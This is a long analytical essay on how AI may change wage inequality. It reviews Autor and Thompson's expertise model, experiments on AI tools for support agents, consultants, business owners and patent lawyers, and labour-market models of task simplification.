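Inequality between the top and the bottom grows in every row, even as machines destroy the value of more expertise, because the best-paid workers are still more expert than the machines and become more productive by using them. The 90/10 ratio falls to 1 only when machines pass 0.9 and the worker at the 90th percentile also drops to the basic wage. Automation that moves from less expert to more expert work therefore widens pay gaps for a long time before it closes them.

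Autor's hopeful case depends on machines taking over difficult tasks while people keep easier ones. Autor and Thompson note that the general structure of their model allows tasks to be automated in any order. Suppose that diagnosis requires expertise of 0.9, which 10 per cent of workers have, and the rest of a doctor's work requires 0.7, which 30 per cent have. If AI takes over diagnosis alone, the share of workers who can do the job rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The job still requires good training, and its pay need not fall to the basic wage.

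The model leaves out a large part of inequality. It assumes that any two workers who qualify for an occupation produce the same amount in it and earn the same, so a brilliant lawyer earns no more than a barely competent one. Because it is a theory about who can enter an occupation, it may largely miss the widening differences within groups of occupations that Erosa and colleagues found. The bell curve also plays no part, because the model only ranks workers by expertise, and pay depends on how many rank high enough to do each job.

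### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson had to measure how expert each task was without using pay, since pay is what they wanted to explain. They used the wording of official job descriptions. Specialists coin words for things they discuss often and other people rarely do. An economist says "elasticity" to a colleague because it is shorter than "the percentage change in one variable caused by the percentage change in another." A job description written for the general public should contain such a word only when the writer cannot easily avoid it.

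By their definition, an expert word is rare and appears mostly in a predictable field. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually appears in writing about economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it could appear in a novel, a legal judgment or a medical textbook, so it scores lower. They took word frequencies from a 1995 guide to the vocabulary of American schoolbooks and other reading matter, in which "luminance" is roughly a thousand times less common than "color". They lowered the scores of the rarest words that American fourth-graders know, so that old-fashioned words such as "mop" wouldn't count as expertise.

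A task's score is the average score of the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average score of its tasks. The average American job in 1980 scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation across occupations. Proofreaders score −0.41 and electricians 0.91.

Autor and Thompson then compared the US Labor Department's job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018, for 303 occupations that cover nearly the whole workforce. Because the two sets describe the same tasks in different words, the researchers used a language model to match tasks by meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977.

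For example, file clerks lost about 13 per cent of their tasks, including punching data onto cards. These tasks were simpler than the rest, so losing them raised the job's average expertise by 0.23. But the clerks also gained a task, typing file numbers and similar details into a computer, which scored so low that it reduced the average by 0.28, leaving the job slightly less expert overall.

### Pay and employment, 1980 to 2018

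Occupations with expertise scores one standard deviation higher paid roughly 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018. (These are log differences, which slightly understate the true percentages.) Much of this gap reflects schooling. When Autor and Thompson compare occupations in the same broad group whose workers have similar education, the figures fall to about 7 and 12 per cent. Their later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, presents the larger figures as if they already accounted for education, which overstates how much expertise adds to pay beyond what schooling explains.

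The more important results concern change over time. The table gives the estimated effects of changes in an occupation's expertise and in its number of tasks, each with the other held constant.

| Change in an occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | up 1.8% | down 5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | up 3.3% | up 14% |

When an occupation gains tasks, employers want more of its workers, so pay and employment rise together. When it starts to require more expertise, fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. When it requires less, more people qualify, so relative pay falls and relative employment rises. In this model, losing the easy tasks raises workers' pay, whereas in the usual task model, losing tasks can only reduce demand for them.

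The pay results hold whether expertise changed because tasks disappeared or because new ones were added. The employment results depend almost entirely on tasks that disappeared, because the estimate for new tasks is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at the tasks each occupation involved before most of the computerisation happened. They had a language model sort tasks into routine and non-routine, and its answers matched their own in 89 of the 100 cases they checked. Half of all listed tasks were routine in 1977, but less than a third were in 2018. They then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished. Over the following four decades, pay did worse in occupations with larger predicted falls in expertise and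 better in those with larger predicted rises.

This would solve an old puzzle about computers. Occupations full of routine tasks lost jobs almost everywhere in the rich world, yet their wages did not consistently fall. Wages should have fallen where routine tasks were the hardest part of the job and risen where they were the easiest, as happened with the two kinds of clerk.

The matching prediction for employment holds up less well. Across all 300 occupations in this test, the effect on employment is close to zero. It becomes large and statistically clear only when Autor and Thompson drop four occupations in which employment collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. Autor and Thompson assume that every job keeps some tasks only people can do, but these four cases suggest that some jobs keep too few to survive. Dropping them may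 be reasonable for testing the theory, but they matter to workers whose own occupations could collapse in the same way.

### Which pay gaps narrow?

When the expert part of a job is automated, more people can do the job and its pay falls. If the simple part is automated instead, fewer people qualify and those who remain earn more. The effect on inequality depends on how well the job paid to begin with.

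Inventory clerks earned 9 per cent more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46 per cent more. Computers had opened inventory clerking, a middle-paid job, to more workers, and it became low-paid. If they had opened a highly paid profession instead, its pay would have moved closer to everyone else's.

Taxi driving is a simpler example of an opened occupation. Autor told Mounk that drivers used to need two abilities, handling a car and knowing the routes. Ride-hailing apps supplied the routes, so a person could start work in a city they had never visited. This gave many people a new way to earn money, but established drivers faced more competition. Driverless taxis now threaten to automate the driving as well, which could eliminate the work that the apps opened to newcomers.

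Opening an occupation to less expert workers can turn out badly, as it did in early factories. A blacksmith filed every part of a musket to fit, so even two muskets he made from the same design had no interchangeable parts. Mass production split such work into simple steps, and factories hired children and unmarried women to do them at very low pay. Output surged, but Autor says working-class living standards took five decades to start rising.

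In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson apply this reasoning to AI. For a senior software engineer, writing standard code and looking up syntax are minor chores. If AI does them, she spends more time on design, and her pay probably rises. For a junior engineer, writing working code is his most expert task. When AI takes that over, the theory implies lower starting pay and perhaps more jobs for people who know what they want to build but have little technical training. AI would then widen pay gaps within the profession while making it easier to join.

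Autor expects the pay gap in medicine to narrow from both sides. Doctors' pay may fall as AI learns to diagnose, which is one of their most expert tasks, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants may earn more by taking on work that only doctors could do before.

Automation can also lower the expertise an occupation requires and later raise it. Software that tracked stock and directed workers removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs, and Amazon hired enormous numbers of people to do the rest. Its robots may now take over the carrying and picking. The remaining jobs would then be fewer, more technical and better paid.

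### How well does the method hold up?

Rare words are an imperfect guide to scarce ability. Dental assistants score 2.11 and computer scientists 1.33, yet computer scientists earn more than twice as much. Dentistry has its own vocabulary, while programmers and scientists often describe difficult work in common words such as "develop" and "test". Managers' tasks also look easy because their descriptions consist of phrases like "improve efficiency". Among managerial occupations, those with higher scores pay somewhat less. Autor and Thompson acknowledge these faults but argue that they matter less when one follows an occupation over time, since a job with a misleading vocabulary in 1977 probably still had one in 2018.

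The measure Autor and Thompson use also doesn't quite match their model. It averages the difficulty of all the tasks in an occupation, but in the model the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. If a computer took over half of a surgeon's moderately difficult tasks, the average might fall, but no more people would be able to perform the operations.

Even with a perfect measure of expertise, the theory would explain only part of what happened to wages. Changes in expertise account for about 4 per cent of the differences in wage growth between occupations. The clerks' wages diverged unusually far. At the average rate Autor and Thompson estimate, a divergence that large would require the clerks' expertise to have moved apart by about 2.7 standard deviations, twice the distance between a proofreader and an electrician. Other forces must have contributed, and the growth of online shopping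 is an obvious possible cause of the boom in inventory work.

The test based on routine tasks raises a similar doubt. An occupation's potential change in expertise predicts its pay very well but its measured change in expertise only weakly. If the potential change affected pay solely through measured expertise, one extra standard deviation of measured expertise would have to roughly quadruple pay, but the direct estimate is an 18 per cent increase. Measurement noise probably explains some of this gap, because it makes the direct estimate too small. The rest suggests that jobs with simple routine tasks also did well for reasons unrelated to entry.

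The number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk, with a computer, could do the accounts of several firms, and firms needed only so much accounting. Autor and Thompson exclude this explanation by assuming that demand grows strongly when a service gets cheaper, though they concede that the alternative is plausible. It would change the lesson for inequality, because a shortage of customers doesn't protect wages the way a shortage of qualified people does.

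The evidence also doesn't clearly show whose pay changed. When average pay falls in an occupation that automation has opened to less skilled workers, existing workers may be earning less, or the newcomers may be pulling down the average. A warehouse worker who used to earn less elsewhere could be better off even as the occupation's average falls. Autor and Thompson find signs of both effects but cannot separate them reliably, and they describe their evidence overall as "illustrative rather than definitive."

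### Will AI only advise?

Autor assumed in his 2024 essay that people would keep making the decisions. He wrote that AI's main role would be to "advise, coach and alert" them, and compared it to radar, without which air traffic controllers could do little more than squint at the sky. Tools like radar create expertise, whereas satellite navigation made London taxi drivers' expertise unnecessary.

Mounk asked why people would keep making the decisions if machines came to judge better than doctors. He suggested that work might divide between a small caste of experts and a large pool of interchangeable, low-paid workers. Autor granted that machines might eventually diagnose patients without people, though he expects the two to collaborate for quite a while first. MAI-DxO diagnosed hard cases far better than doctors did, which makes that collaboration look less secure than it did in 2024.

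Autor's own example of bank tellers suggests the same thing. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and at first employed more tellers, who spent more of their time selling loans and investments. Then customers moved online, and the number of tellers is now falling. If decision-support software follows this course, nurse practitioners might gain from it for some years and then lose the work to it.

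Autor accepts that when workers become more productive, some fields need fewer of them. Farming employed about 35 per cent of Americans in 1900 and employs about 1 per cent now, although people eat no less. But he considers the demand for health care, education and software almost limitless, so cheaper services could mean more work in those fields. He also expects new kinds of expertise to appear, as flying and air traffic control did after aircraft were invented. He admits that the people who gain from this new work will seldom be the ones whose skills lost value, and that automation has lately outpaced the creation of new work.

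### Licences and employers

In the model, anyone who can do a job may take it, but in medicine and law people also need a licence. Nurse practitioners got theirs only after new training courses, a certification system and changes to state rules, all of which the American Medical Association, the doctors' main lobby, opposed. Autor calls that battle "hard-fought (and perhaps never-ending)", and he and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist again when AI enables other staff to do more.

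If the guilds succeed, AI could have the opposite effect on pay. Suppose it does half the work of diagnosis, but the law still requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis. Diagnosis then requires less expertise, but licensing keeps the number of doctors the same, and each treats more patients. As long as people want the extra care, doctors earn more, and the pay gap between them and nurses widens.

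Autor replies that societies write these rules and can rewrite them, as the history of nurse practitioners shows. That history began in the early 1960s, so it also shows how slow the process is. Autor also argues that AI is dangerous when used by people without basic training, so reformers can't simply abolish licences. Somebody has to certify who has that training. His proposal needs more levels of qualification, each with its own permitted tasks, and an established profession could contest every new boundary.

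Employers such as hospitals could also choose between software that helps nurses make harder decisions and software that tells lower-paid staff exactly what to do. Autor warns about the second option. In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor described factories where managers planned each worker's day and gave written instructions for every task. Workers in such jobs needed skill but used little judgement, which later made them easy for computers to replace.

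Autor answers that technology does not settle these choices. North Korea has used nuclear physics to build weapons but no civilian power stations, while Japan has done the reverse. He calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable." The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class* adds the condition that societies invest in supporting workers rather than replacing them. This is a fair defence against the charge of naivety, but it gives a hospital manager no reason to choose the nurse over the cheaper arrangement. The manager would have a reason if the better-trained worker produced enough extra value to cover her higher wage, or if regulators and unions intervened.

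Employers may also stop training beginners. A law firm that uses AI to do its juniors' work saves money immediately and can hope to hire experienced lawyers from its rivals later. If every firm does this, no new lawyers will gain experience. Autor and Thompson think institutions will provide the training instead, as medical residencies, apprenticeships and flight simulators already do in some fields. They note that some trainees in these arrangements are unpaid and others have to pay. Whether people could enter an expert occupation would then depend partly on whether they could afford to train without a salary.

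## Does AI help weaker workers catch up?

Long training would matter less if a beginner with an AI tool could do a veteran's work within weeks. Many researchers have tested this by giving a tool to some workers but not others. In most of these experiments, the weaker workers gained more, at least while they were using the tool. Far fewer researchers have checked what people can do once the tool is gone. Autor has now done so with patent lawyers, and the results complicate his hope that AI could narrow wage inequality.

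### Catching up with the tool in hand

Noy and Zhang, the students whose work Autor praised at Brookings, ran one of the earliest experiments. In 2023 they assigned 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs and gave a randomly chosen half of them ChatGPT. People with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher. The gap between good and bad writers shrank. But the tasks were close to ideal for a chatbot, because they were short and required no knowledge of a particular client or company.

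In a study published in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined how an AI assistant affected customer-support agents doing their real jobs. A company gave more than 5,000 agents the assistant, which suggested what to say to customers. Leigh (2026) recounts in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, while less skilled and less experienced agents resolved around 30 per cent more problems per hour. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

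The most experienced agents hardly improved. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so its suggestions offered them little new but gave everybody else access to their methods. The company introduced it in stages rather than at random, so the researchers had to compare agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. This design is weaker than a randomised trial, though the study's size and use of real customers make up for much of that weakness.

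In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that the AI handled well, those who used it worked faster and better. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, a review of this research, consultants who started below the average improved by 43 per cent and those above it by 17 per cent. At those rates, a consultant who scored 4 out of 10 without the AI would score about 5.7 with it, and one who scored 6 would score about 7.0, so the stronger consultant's lead would shrink from 50 per cent to 23 per cent.

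These three studies compared people with similar education or in the same job, whereas the college premium concerns people with different amounts of schooling. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) compared adults with and without education beyond high school. They gave everyone the same business problem online, offered money for good answers, and randomly gave some participants an AI assistant. The sample was 1,174 people aged 25 to 45, according to AIgazine's *AI Narrowing the Skills Gap*. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without AI and 0.139 higher with it, so the gap was about three quarters smaller with AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group beat roughly 71 per cent of the other group without AI and 56 per cent with it.

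A high mark for an answer doesn't prove that a business would find it valuable. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) describes a trial at Bocconi University in Milan in which 1,053 first-year students analysed a business case. The control group averaged 2.09 on a five-point scale, and ChatGPT raised marks by 0.86. Training in causal reasoning made students' ideas more varied but slightly lowered their marks. Under the marking scheme, polished, standard answers apparently scored higher, and AI can supply those to anyone. Experiments that rely on such marks may therefore overstate how far weaker workers catch up in the rarest kinds of thinking.

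Gaps can also close because strong workers put in less effort. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, found that AI gave professional illustrators quick early progress but made further effort much less worthwhile. Many accepted lower final quality to save time. If the best illustrators did this, the measured gap would narrow without anyone's skills improving.

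### When stronger workers gain more

The clearest contrary result comes from Kenya, where Nicholas Otis and his co-authors, from Berkeley and Harvard, ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners. They randomly gave each owner either a standard business guide or an AI mentor built on GPT-4, then tracked revenue and profit. On average the mentor made no difference. But NHPR's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* reports that owners who had been doing well did just over 20 per cent better with the AI, while those who had been doing badly did about 10 per cent worse. The weaker owners asked about particularly hard problems and could not tell which advice would help.

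Researchers chose the tasks in the writing and consulting experiments, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask the AI, what to believe and what to act on. Their results also depended on customers rather than graders. Most well-paid jobs share these conditions, even though running a business is unusual work.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar problem among the consultants. On a task chosen because the AI handled it badly, those who used AI were about a fifth less likely to reach the right answer. The task did not look much harder than the others, which is why the researchers call the boundary of the AI's abilities jagged. A consultant who knows the subject well is more likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

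Knowledge of the subject also mattered at IG Group, a derivatives trading firm. Researchers at Harvard Business School asked 78 employees to write investment analysis articles. Twelve were web analysts who did such work every day, 26 were marketing specialists, and 40 were technology specialists with no background in it. AI Productivity's *AI Cut Writing Time 75% but Couldn't Close the Expertise Gap* reports that writing time fell by three quarters with AI, but the people who knew the subject still produced better work. The groups were small, and the newcomers may have partly caught up, but the result fits Autor's remark that a cookbook helps a fairly good cook and is useless to a terrible one.

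Most of these experiments tested chatbots that supply text or advice. AI *agents* carry out long tasks by themselves, so the user's job is to decide what to ask for and check the result. *Who the Agent Rewards* argues that expertise helps users more with agents than with chatbots, and cites Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. People who choose to use such a product differ in many ways besides expertise, so usage data are weaker evidence than a trial. But when Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals for *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, they found behaviour that would give experts this advantage. Experts more often divided up the work, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often handed over the task, pasted in the result and checked it superficially.

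People still cite a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on materials scientists as evidence that AI helps the strongest workers most. MIT, where he had been a doctoral student, disavowed the paper in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data, so the paper should not be used as evidence.

Experiments may disagree partly because they were run at different stages of AI's improvement. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers who either do each task themselves or delegate it to a machine. The effect on inequality depends on how good the machine is compared with the workers, and on whether workers who are good at one task tend to be good at others. In many cases they study, inequality falls and then rises as the machine improves.

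In an invented example, Ann and Ben both draft and review documents, and each one's output equals their drafting skill multiplied by their reviewing skill. Ann drafts at level 6 and reviews at level 5, while Ben drafts at level 2 and reviews at level 6. Each uses AI for drafting once it drafts better than they do.

| AI's drafting skill | Ann's output | Ben's output | Higher output divided by lower |
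|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 40 | 48 | 1.2 |

At first AI helps only Ben, so he catches up. Then he pulls ahead because he is better at reviewing, and the gap reopens in his favour. An experiment run when the AI was at level 4 would show only the catching up. The best-known equalising results come from models released by early 2023, which were far weaker than current ones, so those results are a poor guide to what happens once AI outperforms everyone at the task.

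### The patent-law experiment

To find out whether beginners learn anything from using AI, researchers have to test them without it afterward. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues did this with American patent lawyers in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026). The claims in a patent define what its owner can stop others from copying, and a careless word can narrow that protection. Lawyers usually need years of supervised practice to write good claims, and other patent lawyers can judge the results.

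Junghwan Park's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, explains the experiment's design. The researchers approached 24 law firms that did patent work for Google, and 11 took part. The firms put forward 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the introductory stage. Within each firm, the researchers randomly assigned these lawyers to two groups, balanced for experience. In total, 90 lawyers received an AI writing tool called InFlow for three months, and 43 did not. InFlow could rewrite a passage, insert text, look for inconsistencies, and comment on a draft as an editor, an expert or an ordinary reader might. The other lawyers used their usual legal software, received no generative AI writing tool from the researchers, and could try InFlow afterwards.

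After 10 days, and again after 90, every lawyer drafted part of a patent for a fictional invention from the inventor's notes and drawings. Only the group with InFlow could use AI for these drafts. At 90 days the lawyers also took a test without AI, in which they corrected a patent draft full of errors and listed its strengths and weaknesses. Some of the errors were "patent profanity", the profession's term for words such as "must" and "essential" that needlessly narrow a client's rights.

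Two lawyers from an independent firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. They scored, from 1 to 5, how well the patent would stand up in court, its technical accuracy, its completeness, its clarity and its "strategic ambiguity", which means wording broad enough to cover variations on the invention. The table gives the differences as multiples of the standard deviation of the control group's scores.

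| Test | Lawyers who finished, without and with InFlow | Advantage of the InFlow group |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting after 10 days, with AI | 35 and 70 | 0.34 |
| Drafting after 90 days, with AI | 31 and 67 | 0.38 |
| Reviewing after 90 days, without AI | 29 and 62 | 0.32 on average; 0.45 for seniors and none for juniors |

An advantage of 0.34 is equivalent to rising about 10 percentile points among the lawyers without the tool. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years' experience, gained more than seniors in drafting. In the review without AI, only the seniors had benefited on average. In *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary, Autor and his co-author Tanya Rodchenko add that the juniors' results split into "more strong scores and more low scores".

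Autor described AI to *Fortune* as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). *Performance* here means what a worker produces with a tool, and *skill* means what the worker can do alone. Two pupils with calculators may get the same marks in arithmetic even if only one can multiply without one.

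AI can narrow the gap between juniors' and seniors' performance while widening the gap in their unaided skill. Suppose seniors start one standard deviation ahead on both. If AI improves juniors' drafts by 0.5 standard deviations and seniors' by 0.3 (both invented figures), the performance gap falls to 0.8. If three months of using AI then raises seniors' unaided skill by 0.45 and leaves juniors' unchanged, as in the reviewing test, the skill gap grows to 1.45.

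Autor's explanation is that people need "foundational mental models" before they can learn from the tool. When the AI suggests a claim, a senior lawyer can work out why it is better or worse than her own, while a junior may just accept it. He warned young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence."

### How far to trust the result

The finding about juniors rests on only 24 people who finished the reviewing test, seven of them from the group without InFlow. Based on sample sizes alone, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction for juniors and about 0.5 for seniors, before any statistical adjustments that might reduce it. The juniors might therefore have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost a good deal. It is safer to conclude that AI users as a whole did not lose skill over three months than that juniors learned less than seniors.

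The test may also have favoured the seniors. The researchers say reviewing resembles the judgement work that senior lawyers normally do without AI. Nobody had to draft a patent unaided, so the study could have missed an improvement in the juniors' drafting. AI had also written the flawed document, and the lawyers with InFlow had just spent three months correcting AI's writing. The seniors may have become better at spotting AI's typical mistakes rather than at law in general, though firms will need that ability too.

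Autor's preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers and for reviewing tests in both rounds, but the lawyers took the reviewing test only at the end. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with seven people in one group, a couple of unusually able lawyers could change the result. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything, though the dropout rate was almost the same in both groups, at about a third.

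Google made the tool, conducted the study and paid its direct costs. All six of Autor's co-authors work there, and Autor is a visiting fellow. The participating firms do patent work for Google, and Google's in-house lawyers helped write the marking criteria. According to the registered plan, the group with the tool was twice as large partly because of "Google product user acquisition goals". Lichtenberg reports that MIT's ethics committee judged that MIT was not engaged in the research, while Google called the paper independent research that Autor did as part of his fellowship.

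The findings that AI improves drafts and makes senior lawyers sharper deserve the most suspicion, because they would help a company sell AI to law firms. The researchers did guard against bias with random assignment, a public plan and outside graders who did not know who had used AI. Google also had nothing obvious to gain from the finding that its tool taught juniors nothing on average.

### Learning from AI, or leaning on it

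Other studies disagree about whether beginners keep what they gain. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, the education gap returned in a follow-up exercise without AI. Heavy use of the assistant produced good answers to the original problem even when people made little effort, but only people who combined heavy use with sustained effort did substantially better work later without it. People chose how hard to work, so those who did both may simply have been more able or motivated.

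The customer-support study is more encouraging, because agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster during technical outages than they had before it arrived. Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI did better on a writing test a day later. In a 2026 trial by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, law students who used AI from the start of a series of legal tasks did better on later work without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. As Midwest Frontier AI points out, the comparison group could also use AI, but only for a final edit, so the trial tested when to use AI, not whether to use it.

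Much of the difference may come from what people had to learn. A support agent can reuse a well-phrased reply the next day, and a learner can pick up the features of a good letter by reading one. But finding what is wrong with a patent requires knowing why certain words cause trouble in court, which a finished draft does not explain. AI might therefore teach beginners the parts of a profession that are easier to imitate, while they still have to learn the better-paid parts through slow practice. Ma and colleagues found a related conflict among the 20 professionals they studied, whose ways of working tended to preserve either their understanding or their ability to finish the task.

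But experience does not guarantee that people keep their skills. Scientific American describes a study of specialists in Poland who examine the inside of the body with a flexible camera. After they began using AI to spot suspicious growths, they found growths less often when they worked without it. The study compared periods before and after the AI arrived, so other changes could have contributed. The AI also pointed at the growths while the doctors watched, whereas the patent lawyers had to decide whether to accept each suggestion. If seniors stop exercising judgement, though, they may lose the advantage that the patent study found. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) raises the longer-term concern that today's gains come mainly from experts who learned their work before AI existed. A three-month trial with lawyers who trained without AI cannot show whether the next generation will reach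 the same level.

### Why equal output need not bring equal pay

Even when gains in output last, their effect on wages depends on how employers pay. Suppose a veteran support agent handles three calls an hour, a novice handles two, and both earn $8 a call. With AI, the novice handles 2.6 calls an hour, while the veteran still handles three.

| | Veteran's hourly pay | Novice's hourly pay | Ratio |
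|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $24.00 | $16.00 | 1.5 |
| With AI, still $8 a call | $24.00 | $20.80 | 1.15 |
| With AI, after competition cuts the rate to $6.50 | $19.50 | $16.90 | 1.15 |

The pay gap narrows equally in both cases with AI. At the old rate the novice gains nearly $5 an hour, while at the lower rate the novice gains 90 cents and the veteran loses $4.50. If the company pays both a fixed hourly wage based on length of service, their pay doesn't change and the company or its customers get the benefit. The veterans, whose conversations helped train the assistant, have no automatic claim to a share of that benefit.

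For AI to narrow the wage gap, the improvement in a novice's work must also depend on the novice's own contribution. If people paste in the AI's answer unchanged, weak and strong workers will hand in equally good work, and an experimenter will record that the gap in quality has closed. But an employer could get the same answer without either worker, and a worker's pay depends on what the employer would lose if that worker left. Experiments that compare two people using AI rarely test the AI on its own. Economists who model the whole labour market therefore distinguish automation, which replaces the worker, from simplification, which lets a less skilled worker do the job.

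Most jobs also involve more than the task in the experiment. Suppose a senior lawyer is 50 per cent more productive than a junior at everything, and drafting makes up a quarter of the job's value. If AI makes the junior as productive as the senior at drafting, the senior is still 33 per cent more productive overall. The difference in pay would be larger still if clients valued the remaining work more once drafts became cheap.

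Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that such experiments reveal little about inequality between occupations, or between juniors and seniors who normally do different work. Cruces and colleagues gave people with less schooling a problem that many of them might never meet in their own jobs. Doing nearly as well as graduates would raise their pay only if an employer offered them such work, and in law or medicine they would also need a licence. Experiments on people in the same job still matter for pay, because Erosa and colleagues found that nearly all the growth in American men's wage inequality occurred within broad groups of occupations.

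Clients also pay patent firms to take responsibility for the drafts they submit. Nordqvist notes that the US patent office holds lawyers who use AI to their existing professional duties, including checking that their submissions are accurate. Clients are therefore paying partly for someone who can find the mistake in a convincing draft. If AI makes everyone's drafts good, drafting will earn less of a premium. If it also makes seniors better at reviewing while juniors don't improve, reviewing could earn more, and the pay gap inside the firm could widen even as drafts became more alike.

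AI may also make it harder for employers to tell which workers are good. A law firm partner used to learn a lot about juniors from their first drafts, but will learn much less if AI makes every draft look competent. At first this could equalise pay, since the firm has no basis for paying one junior more than another. But the partner still has to decide whom to trust with a difficult client, and might rely on things AI cannot improve, such as years of experience or the name of a law school. Credentials could then become more valuable even as AI makes the knowledge behind them easier to get.

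## What do models of the whole labour market predict?

An experiment can show whether AI makes a junior lawyer better at drafting, but not how lawyers' pay would change once thousands of other people can draft too. Some of those people would move into legal work, lowering lawyers' pay, and employers in the jobs they left might have to offer more. Economists study these effects with *general equilibrium* models, in which workers can change jobs, and wages and prices adjust across the whole economy.

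Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made an early version of the hopeful case in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They argued that when AI automates one task in a skilled job, people who lacked only the skill for that task can do the job, which lowers the experts' premium and raises many other workers' pay. Most later models that estimate the effect predict narrower pay gaps, but the estimates range from a fall of a third in the 90/10 ratio to a rise of about 9 per cent.

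### Making tasks easier

The closest formal test of Autor's idea comes from Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. Workers in their model have five skills: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Each year they choose among 93 groups of occupations, weighing what a job pays against what they would learn in it. AI can change a task in three ways:

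- *augmentation* lets every worker do the task faster;
- *automation* hands the task to a machine;
- *simplification* lowers the skill the task requires.

Simplification is the new element. A worker who lacks the skill for a task can still attempt it, but does it less well:

productivity in a task = general ability × e^(−0.044 × shortfall²)

The shortfall is the number of steps, on a scale from 1 to 7, by which the worker falls below the task's requirement. The formula squares the shortfall, so it penalises large shortfalls far more than small ones. The table shows what happens when AI lowers the requirement by one step.

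| Worker's shortfall before AI | Productivity lost before | Productivity lost after | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One step | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Three steps | 33% | 16% | 25% |

In this formula, simplification can only help less qualified workers more than better qualified ones, so how much it equalises pay depends on how much simplification AI brings about. To estimate that, the two economists asked several language models to rate the skills required for each of 19,530 tasks, with and without AI. The tasks come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. To estimate how skills affect pay, they used test scores, jobs and wages from the same long-running American survey that Freund and Mann used.

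They considered slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers about a quarter of their time, can do 22 per cent of tasks alone, and most often lowers a skill requirement by one step. The 90/10 ratio falls by 24 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the slow scenario and 33 per cent in the rapid one. A 24 per cent fall would take the American ratio from about 4.7 in 2017 to about 3.6, close to its 1980 level. Average pay rises by 28 per cent, although people at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing.

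Augmentation raises average pay by 22 per cent and automation raises it by 8 per cent. Simplification lowers it by 3 per cent, because people learn less from easier tasks, but produces all of the narrowing in wage inequality. When Althoff and Reichardt remove simplification and keep the other two, inequality rises slightly.

In this model, pay gaps narrow because AI helps less skilled people do work that used to be beyond them, as Autor hopes in his essay on the middle class. Automating tasks does little to narrow the gaps, since it usually raises or lowers the productivity of everyone in an occupation by a similar proportion. This differs from the reconstruction of Autor's remark, in which pay gaps narrow because machines take over knowledge work.

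All five skills lose value, verbal skill the most and manual and mathematical skill the least. Among college degrees, law, political science and philosophy fare worst, while engineering and mechanics gain relative to other subjects. Employment and pay often move in opposite directions. For example, architecture and engineering occupations have the largest rise in their share of employment and the largest fall in average pay, as less skilled people enter them.

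These results assume that everyone uses AI, but less educated workers have been slower to take it up. Althoff and Reichardt use American surveys from 2024 to estimate that adopting AI costs between 22 and 28 per cent of what a worker produces, with the highest costs for those who find learning hardest. With these costs included, the 90/10 ratio still falls by 15 per cent, but average pay rises by only 0.3 per cent, so some workers' gains are largely offset by others' losses. The costs will probably fall as the technology matures.

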